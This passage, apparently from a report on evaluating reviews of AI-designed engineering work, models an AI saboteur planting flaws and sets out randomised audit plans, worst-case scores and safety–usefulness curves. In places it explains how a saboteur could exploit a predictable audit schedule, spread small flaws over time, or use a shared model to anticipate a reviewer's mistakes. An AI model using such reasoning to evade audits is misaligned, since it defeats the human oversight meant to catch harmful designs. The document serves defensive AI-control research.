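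A smaller game, without punishment, shows how random audits reduce the worst case. Suppose an AI system delivers two designs. A flaw would cause a loss of 100 in the first and 10 in the second. Experts can audit only one design, and an audit always finds a flaw if the design has one. The saboteur puts a flaw in whichever design gives the largest expected loss. If the experts audit the first design with probability p, a flaw in it causes an expected loss of 100(1 − p), and a flaw in the second causes an expected loss of 10p.

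| Chance of auditing the severe design | Loss if the flaw is there | Loss if the flaw is in the other design | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.909 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Always auditing the severe design is much better than tossing a coin, but it means the other design is never checked. The best plan makes the two losses equal. Setting 100(1 − p) = 10p gives p = 100/110, or about 0.909. The saboteur then gains nothing by preferring either design, even if they know the probabilities. The experts have to keep the draw secret until the designer has submitted both designs.

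The improvement from 10 to 9.1 is small because the losses are so different. If both designs could cause a loss of 100, always auditing the same one would leave a worst case of 100, and choosing at random would halve it.

The same calculation applies to the fixed ranking in "Spending a limited number of expert audits". The experts had time to audit either the pressure vessel or both of the other designs. If they always chose the vessel, a saboteur who knew this could reliably cause a loss of 100 by sabotaging the control logic. Auditing the vessel with probability 0.909, and the other two designs otherwise, lowers the worst-case expected loss to about 91.

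With more designs, some may not need an audit. Suppose the possible losses are 100, 50 and 10, still with only one audit. The best plan is to audit the first design two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, which leaves an expected loss of 33.3 from a flaw in either. The third design needs no audit because a flaw there would cost only 10. Blocki and colleagues prove a similar result for their game. Under the best plan, apart from certain special cases, each target either gets no audits or gives the adversary exactly the same expected payoff as the preferred target.

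Auditing in proportion to loss does slightly worse here, with a worst case of 37.5, though it is always the best plan when there are only two designs and one perfect audit. Golany and colleagues also found that proportional allocation, though common in practice, was not the best policy against either chance or an attacker.

Imperfect audits can remove the benefit of randomising. If audits in the two-design game find only 80% of flaws, auditing the severe design every time still leaves an expected loss of 20 from that design, twice the loss from the other. Moving any audits to the other design would raise the worst-case loss. Randomising helps in this example only if audits find more than 90% of flaws.

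Experts' specialities also limit the choice. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each check only some kinds of violation. For instance, a structural engineer may be unable to audit control software. If the only available expert can audit only the severe design, the worst case in the two-design game stays at 10.

### What the saboteur knows

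A worst-case score assumes that the saboteur knows which class has the largest expected loss. A real saboteur may not have access to the test results, and some simpler assumptions give lower figures. If the saboteur picked one of the four classes at random, the expected loss would be 263 for reviewer A and 5.3 for reviewer B. If the saboteur always chose the most severe class, it would be 1,000 for A and zero for B, assuming B's perfect test record on that class means B catches every such flaw.

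The designer's ignorance therefore protects B more than A. But an organisation can't easily verify what a designer doesn't know. An AI designer built from the same model as the AI reviewer might predict the reviewer's mistakes better than an outsider could. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit plan, like a good cipher, should provide security even when everyone knows how it works.

In many cases, auditors lose nothing by planning for a saboteur who knows how likely they are to check each design. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, by Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, compares attackers who observe the defender's probabilities with attackers who can't. A system based on similar games has helped schedule police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport since 2007. If defenders who can cover a group of targets can also cover only part of it, any plan that is best against an observer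 is also an equilibrium plan against an attacker who can't observe. Design audits usually meet this condition, since experts with time to audit three designs can always audit two. The result can fail when the attacker hits several targets at once, so it may not hold if a saboteur might put flaws in several designs.

The saboteur may also learn more before acting. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack on one city has a 60% chance of success and an attack on a second city has a 30% chance. The defender expects an attack on the first city and can concentrate all protection there or divide it between the two. If the attackers can find out in advance whether the first attack would work, they will switch to the second city 40% of the time. Concentrating the protection would then save an expected 540,000 lives, and dividing it would save 576,000. If the attackers could learn only a little,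 they would always choose the first city, and concentrating the protection would be the better choice.

Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities that fit what the defender knows, then choosing the action with the smallest maximum expected loss across that set. The same method can handle a saboteur with limited skill. Suppose evaluators have good evidence that an AI system could produce a plausible catastrophic flaw at most 20% of the time, and that its other attempts would produce nothing worse than a hazardous flaw. A's worst case would then be 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 50, or 240, instead of 1,000. That evidence may not apply to a new model, so evaluators should also publish the unrestricted score.

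### Small flaws that add up

The basic worst-case score counts only one flaw, but a saboteur might prefer several smaller flaws to one large one. Reviewer B's expected loss from a major flaw is 4, so five such flaws in one design would give an expected loss of 20, more than the 16.7 from one hazardous flaw.

This figure assumes that engineers repair only the flaws B finds and then release the design. If any catch instead led to a full audit that found the rest, the five flaws would cause a loss only if B missed them all. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and the expected loss is about 0.5. The true expected loss may be higher, because outcomes within one design are usually correlated. Even so, the response to the first catch can matter more than the catch rate.

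A saboteur could also spread flaws over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and an opponent who may break the rules in several of them. An inspection detects any violation in the period it covers, and the game ends at the first detection. Earlier undetected violations still count in the opponent's favour. One possible application is the theft of nuclear material in stages, where the largest reward comes when the thief has enough for a bomb.

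Suppose an AI system delivers four batches of designs and the experts can audit one whole batch. If a flaw they find causes no loss, von Stengel's formula gives each batch a one-in-four chance of being the one audited. The expected losses are:

| Saboteur's plan | Loss if every flaw gets through | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw worth 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Three flaws worth 50 each, in different batches | 150 | 75 |
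| Two flaws in different batches, worth 1 alone and 500 together | 500 | 250 |
| One flaw worth 500 | 500 | 375 |

Splitting the damage gives the audit more chances to stop it, so the pair has a lower expected loss than a single flaw worth 500. The game probably overstates the losses from spread-out flaws, because an organisation that caught one would presumably re-examine the earlier batches.

In von Stengel's model, the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations the opponent intends or what each is worth. The experts could therefore use the same random schedule against one large flaw or several small ones. To estimate the worst case, evaluators still have to decide how many flaws to allow for and report that number with the score.

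### Deterrence and false alarms

Worst-case scores are calculated on the assumption that sabotage will happen. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on inspection games, objects that in practice the vast majority of inspected parties obey the rules, and that inspectors need to know which strategies deter violations. It also notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, a shared interest that is missing from a model of pure conflict.

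Audits can deter cheating when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study people who may lie to obtain benefits or credit. In their model, the expected payoff from a false claim is the payment minus the expected penalty, which is the penalty times the chance of an audit. If an honest claim would bring nothing and the penalty is ten times the payment, an audit chance above 10% makes lying unprofitable. As a real example, Das and colleagues cite China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover.

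It is much less clear what would deter an AI system. An organisation could withdraw a system after catching it, but the threat would work only if the system cared about staying in use. Das and colleagues are cautious even about human claimants. When an audit plan could lead to several patterns of honest and dishonest claims, they judge it by the one that is worst for the auditor. For design reviews, it seems safer to measure the loss if sabotage occurs and to treat any deterrent effect as a bonus.

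A reviewer who flags every design gets a perfect worst-case score of zero, so this score, like the catch rate, should be reported with the false-positive rate.

### Reporting the average and the worst case

Risk analysts disagree about whether averages are useful against deliberate attacks. Rios and Rios Insua explain that Ezell and colleagues defend ordinary probabilistic methods for terrorism, while critics object to treating terrorists' actions as random events. Brown and Cox quote Ezell and colleagues as saying that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns an earthquake or an attacker. An analyst can always estimate how likely each target is to be attacked and calculate an expected loss, but a saboteur may act on information the analyst doesn't have.

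The worst case ignores performance on every class except one, and its upper limit often depends on the class with the fewest tests. If a severe class has no seeded flaws, the upper limit on its miss rate is 100%, so the class contributes its full severity even if reviewers would catch nearly everything in it. The worst case's upper limit is therefore a poor way to rank reviewers, but it is useful for deciding which flaws to seed next.

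Most organisations face both honest errors and possible sabotage, and the best audit plan can depend on how likely sabotage is. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid Defensive Resource Allocations in the Face of a Partially Strategic Attacker*, model this uncertainty with an attacker who may or may not be strategic.

Loosely following Shan and Zhuang's model, suppose honest errors occur in 1% of designs like the more severe one in the two-design game and in 20% of designs like the less severe one. Auditing the more severe design prevents an expected loss of 1 from honest errors, while auditing the less severe one prevents an expected loss of 2. If there is no risk of sabotage, the experts should always audit the less severe design.

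If the chance of sabotage is above 1%, auditing the severe design with probability 0.909 gives a lower total expected loss than always auditing the less severe design. At a 5% chance, for example, the expected loss is about 2.4 rather than 6.

Reporting both scores lets readers make this kind of calculation with their own estimate of the risk. It helps to put them in the same units, by dividing the total severity of the missed flaws by the number of flaws in the test:

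| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted catch rate, tenfold steps | 19% | 93% |
| Average loss per flaw | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Worst-case score | 1,000 | 16.7 |
| Worst-case score at the 95% upper limit | 1,000 | 708 |

Suppose 10% of flaws are deliberate and the test mix represents the honest errors well. The expected loss per flaw is then 0.9 times the average plus 0.1 times the worst case, or about 133 for A and 4.6 for B. Using 708 for B's worst case raises B's expected loss to about 74. This is still lower than A's, but most of it comes from uncertainty about a class in which B has never missed a flaw.

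## Plotting safety against usefulness

None of the scores so far includes the value of the designs. An organisation that audits every design for weeks will release few flaws, but it will also get little benefit from its AI system. A safety–usefulness curve shows both effects by plotting residual loss (the expected loss from flaws that remain after review and audit) against the value of the work delivered.

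### Measuring usefulness

For a batch of designs, evaluators can calculate

usefulness = (value of designs delivered − audit time − cost of delay − cost of rejecting sound designs) / value of the batch without any review

Every quantity on the right can be measured in expert-days. One way to value a batch is by the time human engineers would need to produce the same designs. A batch worth 50 expert-days with a usefulness of 70% then saves 35 expert-days, assuming the human designs would need no audit.

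This formula excludes the loss from missed flaws because the other axis measures it. When auditors wrongly reject a sound design, usefulness falls by the design's value if nobody replaces it, or by the cost of the redesign if engineers replace it. Subtracting both would count the same harm twice.

The value lost to delay depends on how much work waits for each audit. Suppose a batch contains three designs and each loses 0.2 expert-days of value for every day it waits. A ten-day audit lowers the usefulness of a 50-day batch to 76% if it holds up only one design, and to 68% if it holds up all three.

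Software companies face the same problem with code freezes, periods when they block changes to running systems. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Amazon Prime Video's freezes blocked every change regardless of risk and created a lot of extra work for developers. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company where freezes reduced both risk and productivity. The company has since moved towards a system that lets it adjust the balance between the two.

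### Building the curve

Evaluators choose a review policy, such as "audit the designs with the highest loss averted per day", and an audit budget. They then work out which designs the policy would audit and calculate the usefulness and the residual loss, which gives one point on the curve. Repeating the calculation with other budgets gives the rest.

The bracket, pressure vessel and control logic from "Spending a limited number of expert audits" serve as a small example. Suppose the batch is worth 50 expert-days, audits always find the flaw if there is one, and delay and wrongful rejections cause no loss. Without audits, the expected loss is 0.1 + 10 + 2, or 12.1. One policy is to audit the vessel first, then the control logic, then the bracket. The other is to audit in order of suspicion, starting with the bracket, then the control logic, then the vessel. Under both policies, auditing stops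 when the next audit doesn't fit the budget.

| Budget in days | Vessel first: residual loss | Usefulness | By suspicion: residual loss | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.1 | 100% | 12.1 | 100% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 100% | 10.0 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 80% | 10.0 | 90% |
| 14 | 0.1 | 72% | 10.0 | 90% |
| 15 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 70% |

The residual loss reaches zero only because these audits are perfect. If they found 80% of flaws, the vessel-first policy would leave a residual loss of 4.1 after one audit, 2.5 after two and 2.4 after all three. Doubling every assumed flaw rate would double every residual loss without changing the usefulness.

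Varying the threshold at which a review sends designs to audit can also produce a curve. This example uses the earlier batch of 10,000 pressure vessels, 1% of them sabotaged, with catch rates and false-positive rates at two thresholds taken from Shenoy and colleagues' auditors. It assumes that each design is worth 30 expert-days and that every flagged design gets a perfect audit.

| Designs audited | Audit days | Usefulness | Residual loss |
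|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100,000 |
| Suspicion of 54% or more | 31,200 | 90% | 49,000 |
| Suspicion of 30% or more | 73,090 | 76% | 18,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 67% | 0 |

The slope between two points is the loss averted per extra day of auditing. Auditing designs with a suspicion score of at least 54% averts about 1.6 expert-days of loss per day of auditing. Lowering the threshold to 30% averts 0.74 expert-days for each additional day, so the extra audits take more time than they save.

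### When one policy dominates another

One policy dominates another if it leaves no more residual loss at any level of usefulness, and less at some levels. An organisation can then choose the dominant policy without deciding how much usefulness it would give up for safety.

In the three-design example, selecting designs at random dominates selecting them by suspicion, on average over many similar batches. If experts audit each design with a probability of one third, they spend an average of 5 days per batch and leave an expected loss of 8.1. Auditing by suspicion also takes 5 days but leaves an expected loss of 10.0. Random selection does better because it sometimes includes the vessel. Evaluators should therefore plot random selection as a baseline, since a policy that looks sensible may do worse.

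In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) compared several policies at Meta with random selection. Their models estimate how likely each code change is to cause a severe fault that affects users, so that Meta can hold back the riskiest ones at busy times. The test used about 181,000 past changes and 305 severe faults. The table shows the share of those faults that each model would have caught.

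| Model | 5% of changes held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, on average | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Regression model then in use | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on past faults | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on past faults | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

At these three points, iDiffLlama outperforms every other model. Still, holding back 10% of changes would stop about 129 severe faults and delay about 18,000 changes that would not have caused one. Most of these false alarms would only delay work, because developers can wait for the freeze to end or ask a manager for an exception.

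More recent results from Meta show why evaluators should measure safety separately at each setting. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can approve code changes without a human reviewer. Meta relaxed one of the system's limits so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify, instead of the safest 25%. The changes the system reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but their rate should be lower anyway because the system is designed to leave risky changes to people. The paper also gives a single rate for all 535,000 changes reviewed, not one for each limit, so the result doesn't show how much risk the relaxation added.

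### When the curves cross

In the three-design table, the better policy depends on how much audit time is available. With a budget of 5 days, auditing by suspicion reduces the residual loss to 10.0, while the vessel-first policy doesn't reduce it at all. With 10 days, the vessel-first policy reduces it to 2.1, while auditing by suspicion still leaves 10.0.

Curves often cross. Among Abreu and colleagues' models, iCodeLlama caught more faults than the regression model when Meta held back 5% or 10% of changes, but fewer at 50%. The difference at 50% is about five faults, so it could be chance. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* cites a comparison of six learning methods on six medical data sets, in which no method dominated the others on any data set. In their own study with Ron Kohavi, one method dominated on only one of ten data sets.

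A mixture of policies can sometimes beat both. Provost and Fawcett prove that choosing between two classifiers with a weighted coin can achieve any pair of catch rate and false-positive rate on the straight line between them. Likewise, if experts audit the vessel in a random half of all batches and audit nothing in the rest, they spend an average of 5 days per batch and leave an expected loss of 7.1, compared with 10.0 from auditing by suspicion. The organisation must be able to move audit days between batches, so the mixture doesn't help if every batch has a strict limit of 5 days.

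When budgets are flexible, the best selection depends on how many expert-days the organisation would spend to avert one unit of loss:

| Expert-days per unit of loss averted | Best selection |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No audits |
| 1 to 2 | Vessel |
| 2 to 10 | Vessel and control logic |
| Above 10 | All three |

Auditing only the bracket and control logic is not the best choice at any exchange rate between safety and usefulness. A manager who is unsure whether the right rate is 3 or 8 doesn't need to decide, because both lead to the same choice. Researchers use cost curves to make similar comparisons. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that these usually plot expected cost against a figure that combines how common each class is with the relative cost of each error. The preferred model changes where the curves cross.

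### Reducing a curve to one number

The area under a curve is a convenient summary, but it averages over budgets that an organisation may never use. Provost and Fawcett describe two ways to rank 100 cases, half of them positive. One puts 20 positive cases at the top, the other puts 20 negative cases at the bottom, and both order the rest at random. Both have an AUROC of 0.7. But if experts can examine only 20 cases, they find 20 positives with the first ranking and about 12 with the second. If they can examine 80, they find about 42 with the first and all 50 with the second.

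AUROC also ignores whether the scores are realistic probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that estimates an ovarian tumour's chance of being malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, although there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new estimates would never recommend the more extensive surgery. Similarly, an organisation that audits only designs with suspicion scores above a fixed threshold could audit too few if its reviewer's scores are too low.

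Dividing losses by the number of designs delivered can make a safer policy look worse. Evaluations of systems that decline to answer when unsure often use a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the answers given against the share of cases answered. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that one confident mistake can have an excessive effect on the area under this curve. It recommends counting undetected errors as a share of all cases instead. Suppose a strict policy delivers 5 of 100 designs with a total expected loss of 5, and a lenient one delivers all 100 with a total of 20. The loss per delivered design is 1 for the strict policy and 0.2 for the lenient one, although the strict policy's total loss is a quarter as large. Plotting the total loss for the whole batch avoids this problem.

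Research on software defect prediction, which uses models to identify code likely to contain bugs, provides some evidence that standard performance metrics are poor guides to cost savings. In *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (2021), Tunkel and Herbold found no stable relationship between the two. They attributed this to the fact that a small proportion of large pieces of software accounts for most of the cost, which the metrics don't take into account. They concluded that anyone looking for the best model has to consider cost savings directly. In engineering designs, a few catastrophic flaws can similarly account for most of the loss.

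Later work at Nokia followed this advice. In *Costs and Benefits of Machine Learning Software Defect Prediction*, Stradowski and Madeyski (2024) used Herbold's cost model to judge whether defect prediction would pay for itself in testing 5G base stations. The model counts the cost of investigating each warning and the savings when a correct warning catches a defect that would have escaped. Stradowski and Madeyski added the costs of building and running the system, which Herbold's model leaves out. They calculated a profit for both a simple and an advanced version. These are forecasts based on estimates from Nokia staff, partly altered for confidentiality, so they don't show that the system saved money. Evaluators of design reviews should also subtract the cost of building and running an AI reviewer when they calculate usefulness.

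Researchers could easily report more than one number. *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025) surveyed defect-prediction studies and found that most of those using metrics that account for inspection effort reported only one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of AI systems that check scientific claims, gives the area under the curve and the error rates when a system answers 80% and 90% of cases. A design evaluation could similarly give the residual loss at 90%, 80% and 70% usefulness, which would show where two policies' curves cross.

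### What a complete report should show

The invented reviewer B from "Turning severity into weights" can serve as a model. The false alarms and times below are also invented.

| What to report | Reviewer B's results |
|---|---|
| Catch rate for each class, with 95% intervals | Minor: 30 of 60 (37% to 63%). Major: 15 of 25 (39% to 79%). Hazardous: 10 of 12 (52% to 98%). Catastrophic: 3 of 3 (29% to 100%) |
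| Severity weights and their source | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, based on the tenfold dollar steps in the US military scale and fixed before the review |
| Severity-weighted catch rate | 93%, compared with 58% unweighted |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 200 sound designs, or 10% (6% to 15%) |
| Expert time | 1.5 hours per review and 6 days per audit |
| Worst-case score | 16.7, or 708 at the 95% upper limit |
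| Safety–usefulness curve | Residual loss at several levels of usefulness, with the value of the batch and the assumed flaw rates |

The curve should include the results of auditing nothing, auditing everything and selecting designs at random. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a similar comparison in medicine, where a model is worth using only if it leads to better decisions than treating everyone or treating no one. In the pressure-vessel batch, audit time and residual loss add up to 100,000 expert-days whether experts audit nothing or everything. Auditing only designs with a suspicion score of 54% or more reduces the total to 80,200, so the review is worth using on those assumptions.

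Evaluators should also publish the suspicion scores for flawed and sound designs separately. Van Calster and colleagues consider a plot showing the scores for each group essential, along with one that compares predicted probabilities with actual results. Readers can use the scores to calculate the catch rate and false-positive rate at thresholds the evaluators didn't choose. If the scores come with each flaw's severity and the audit times, readers can draw their own curve.

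A second curve based on pessimistic estimates would show how much of the apparent safety depends on a small test. It could use the lower limits of reviewer B's catch rates. It seems best to use the same kind of estimate for every policy being compared, since otherwise two curves may differ only because one uses more cautious estimates.

### A fixed limit on catastrophic misses

Some organisations may not want to trade catastrophic flaws against usefulness. They could set a limit, such as "reviewers must catch at least 80% of catastrophic flaws", and choose the most useful policy that meets it. Provost and Fawcett describe a standard rule of this type, the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which maximises the catch rate subject to a limit on the false-positive rate. A safety limit instead sets a minimum catch rate, and the organisation chooses the policy with the fewest false positives.

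Van Calster and colleagues argue against minimum catch rates. They write that a rule that doctors must find at least 90% of cancers could require very different decision thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms occur. For the pressure vessels, lowering the threshold from 54% to 30% raises the catch rate from 51% to 82%, which would meet an 80% minimum. Each additional catch takes about 1,350 audit days if 1% of designs are sabotaged and about 13,500 if 0.1% are, even though the minimum is the same.

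The strongest practical reason for a limit is that nobody knows the rate of sabotage. An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch 80% of seeded catastrophic flaws without estimating that rate or putting a price on a death. A limit also helps when the organisation benefits from faster work but other people would suffer most of the harm from a collapse. Its managers might then price the loss too low, and in the three-design example any price below 1 leads to no audits.

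Setting a limit on residual loss still requires estimating flaw rates, and the exact limit can matter a lot. At a limit of 2.5 for the three-design batch, auditing the vessel is enough and usefulness is 80%. Lowering the limit to 1.5 also requires auditing the control logic, which reduces usefulness to 72%. Evaluators should therefore report usefulness at several limits.

Enforcing any limit also requires enough evidence. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests systems that identify molecules, sets both a target error rate and a confidence level. An algorithm then chooses the threshold, and the evaluation reports how many cases the system can still answer. Three catches are too few to show that reviewer B's catch rate is above 95%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes at least 59 seeded flaws.

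Meta applies a fixed limit to some of its AI coding tools. According to Adams and colleagues, a set of instructions for one type of code change can qualify for automatic approval only if it has produced a minimum number of completed changes and none caused a production incident in the previous 60 days. The minimum is needed because a few changes without an incident are weak evidence of safety. At the rate of severe faults in Abreu and colleagues' test data, even 1,000 changes would have about an 18% chance of causing none. Sixty days would be far too short for a bridge or a pressure vessel, so a limit for engineering designs would have to rely on seeded flaws.

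An organisation can combine the two approaches by setting a limit for catastrophic flaws and trading off the rest. Suppose it requires an audit of any design whose failure could be catastrophic, and only the vessel qualifies. If averting one unit of loss justifies one expert-day, the vessel's audit takes 10 expert-days and averts a loss of 10, so the benefit equals the time spent. If the vessel's chance of a flaw were 0.2% instead of 1%, the audit would avert a loss of only 2, and the rule would use 8 more expert-days per batch than the averted loss justifies. Publishing that figure would let managers and regulators judge whether the extra protection is worth the time.
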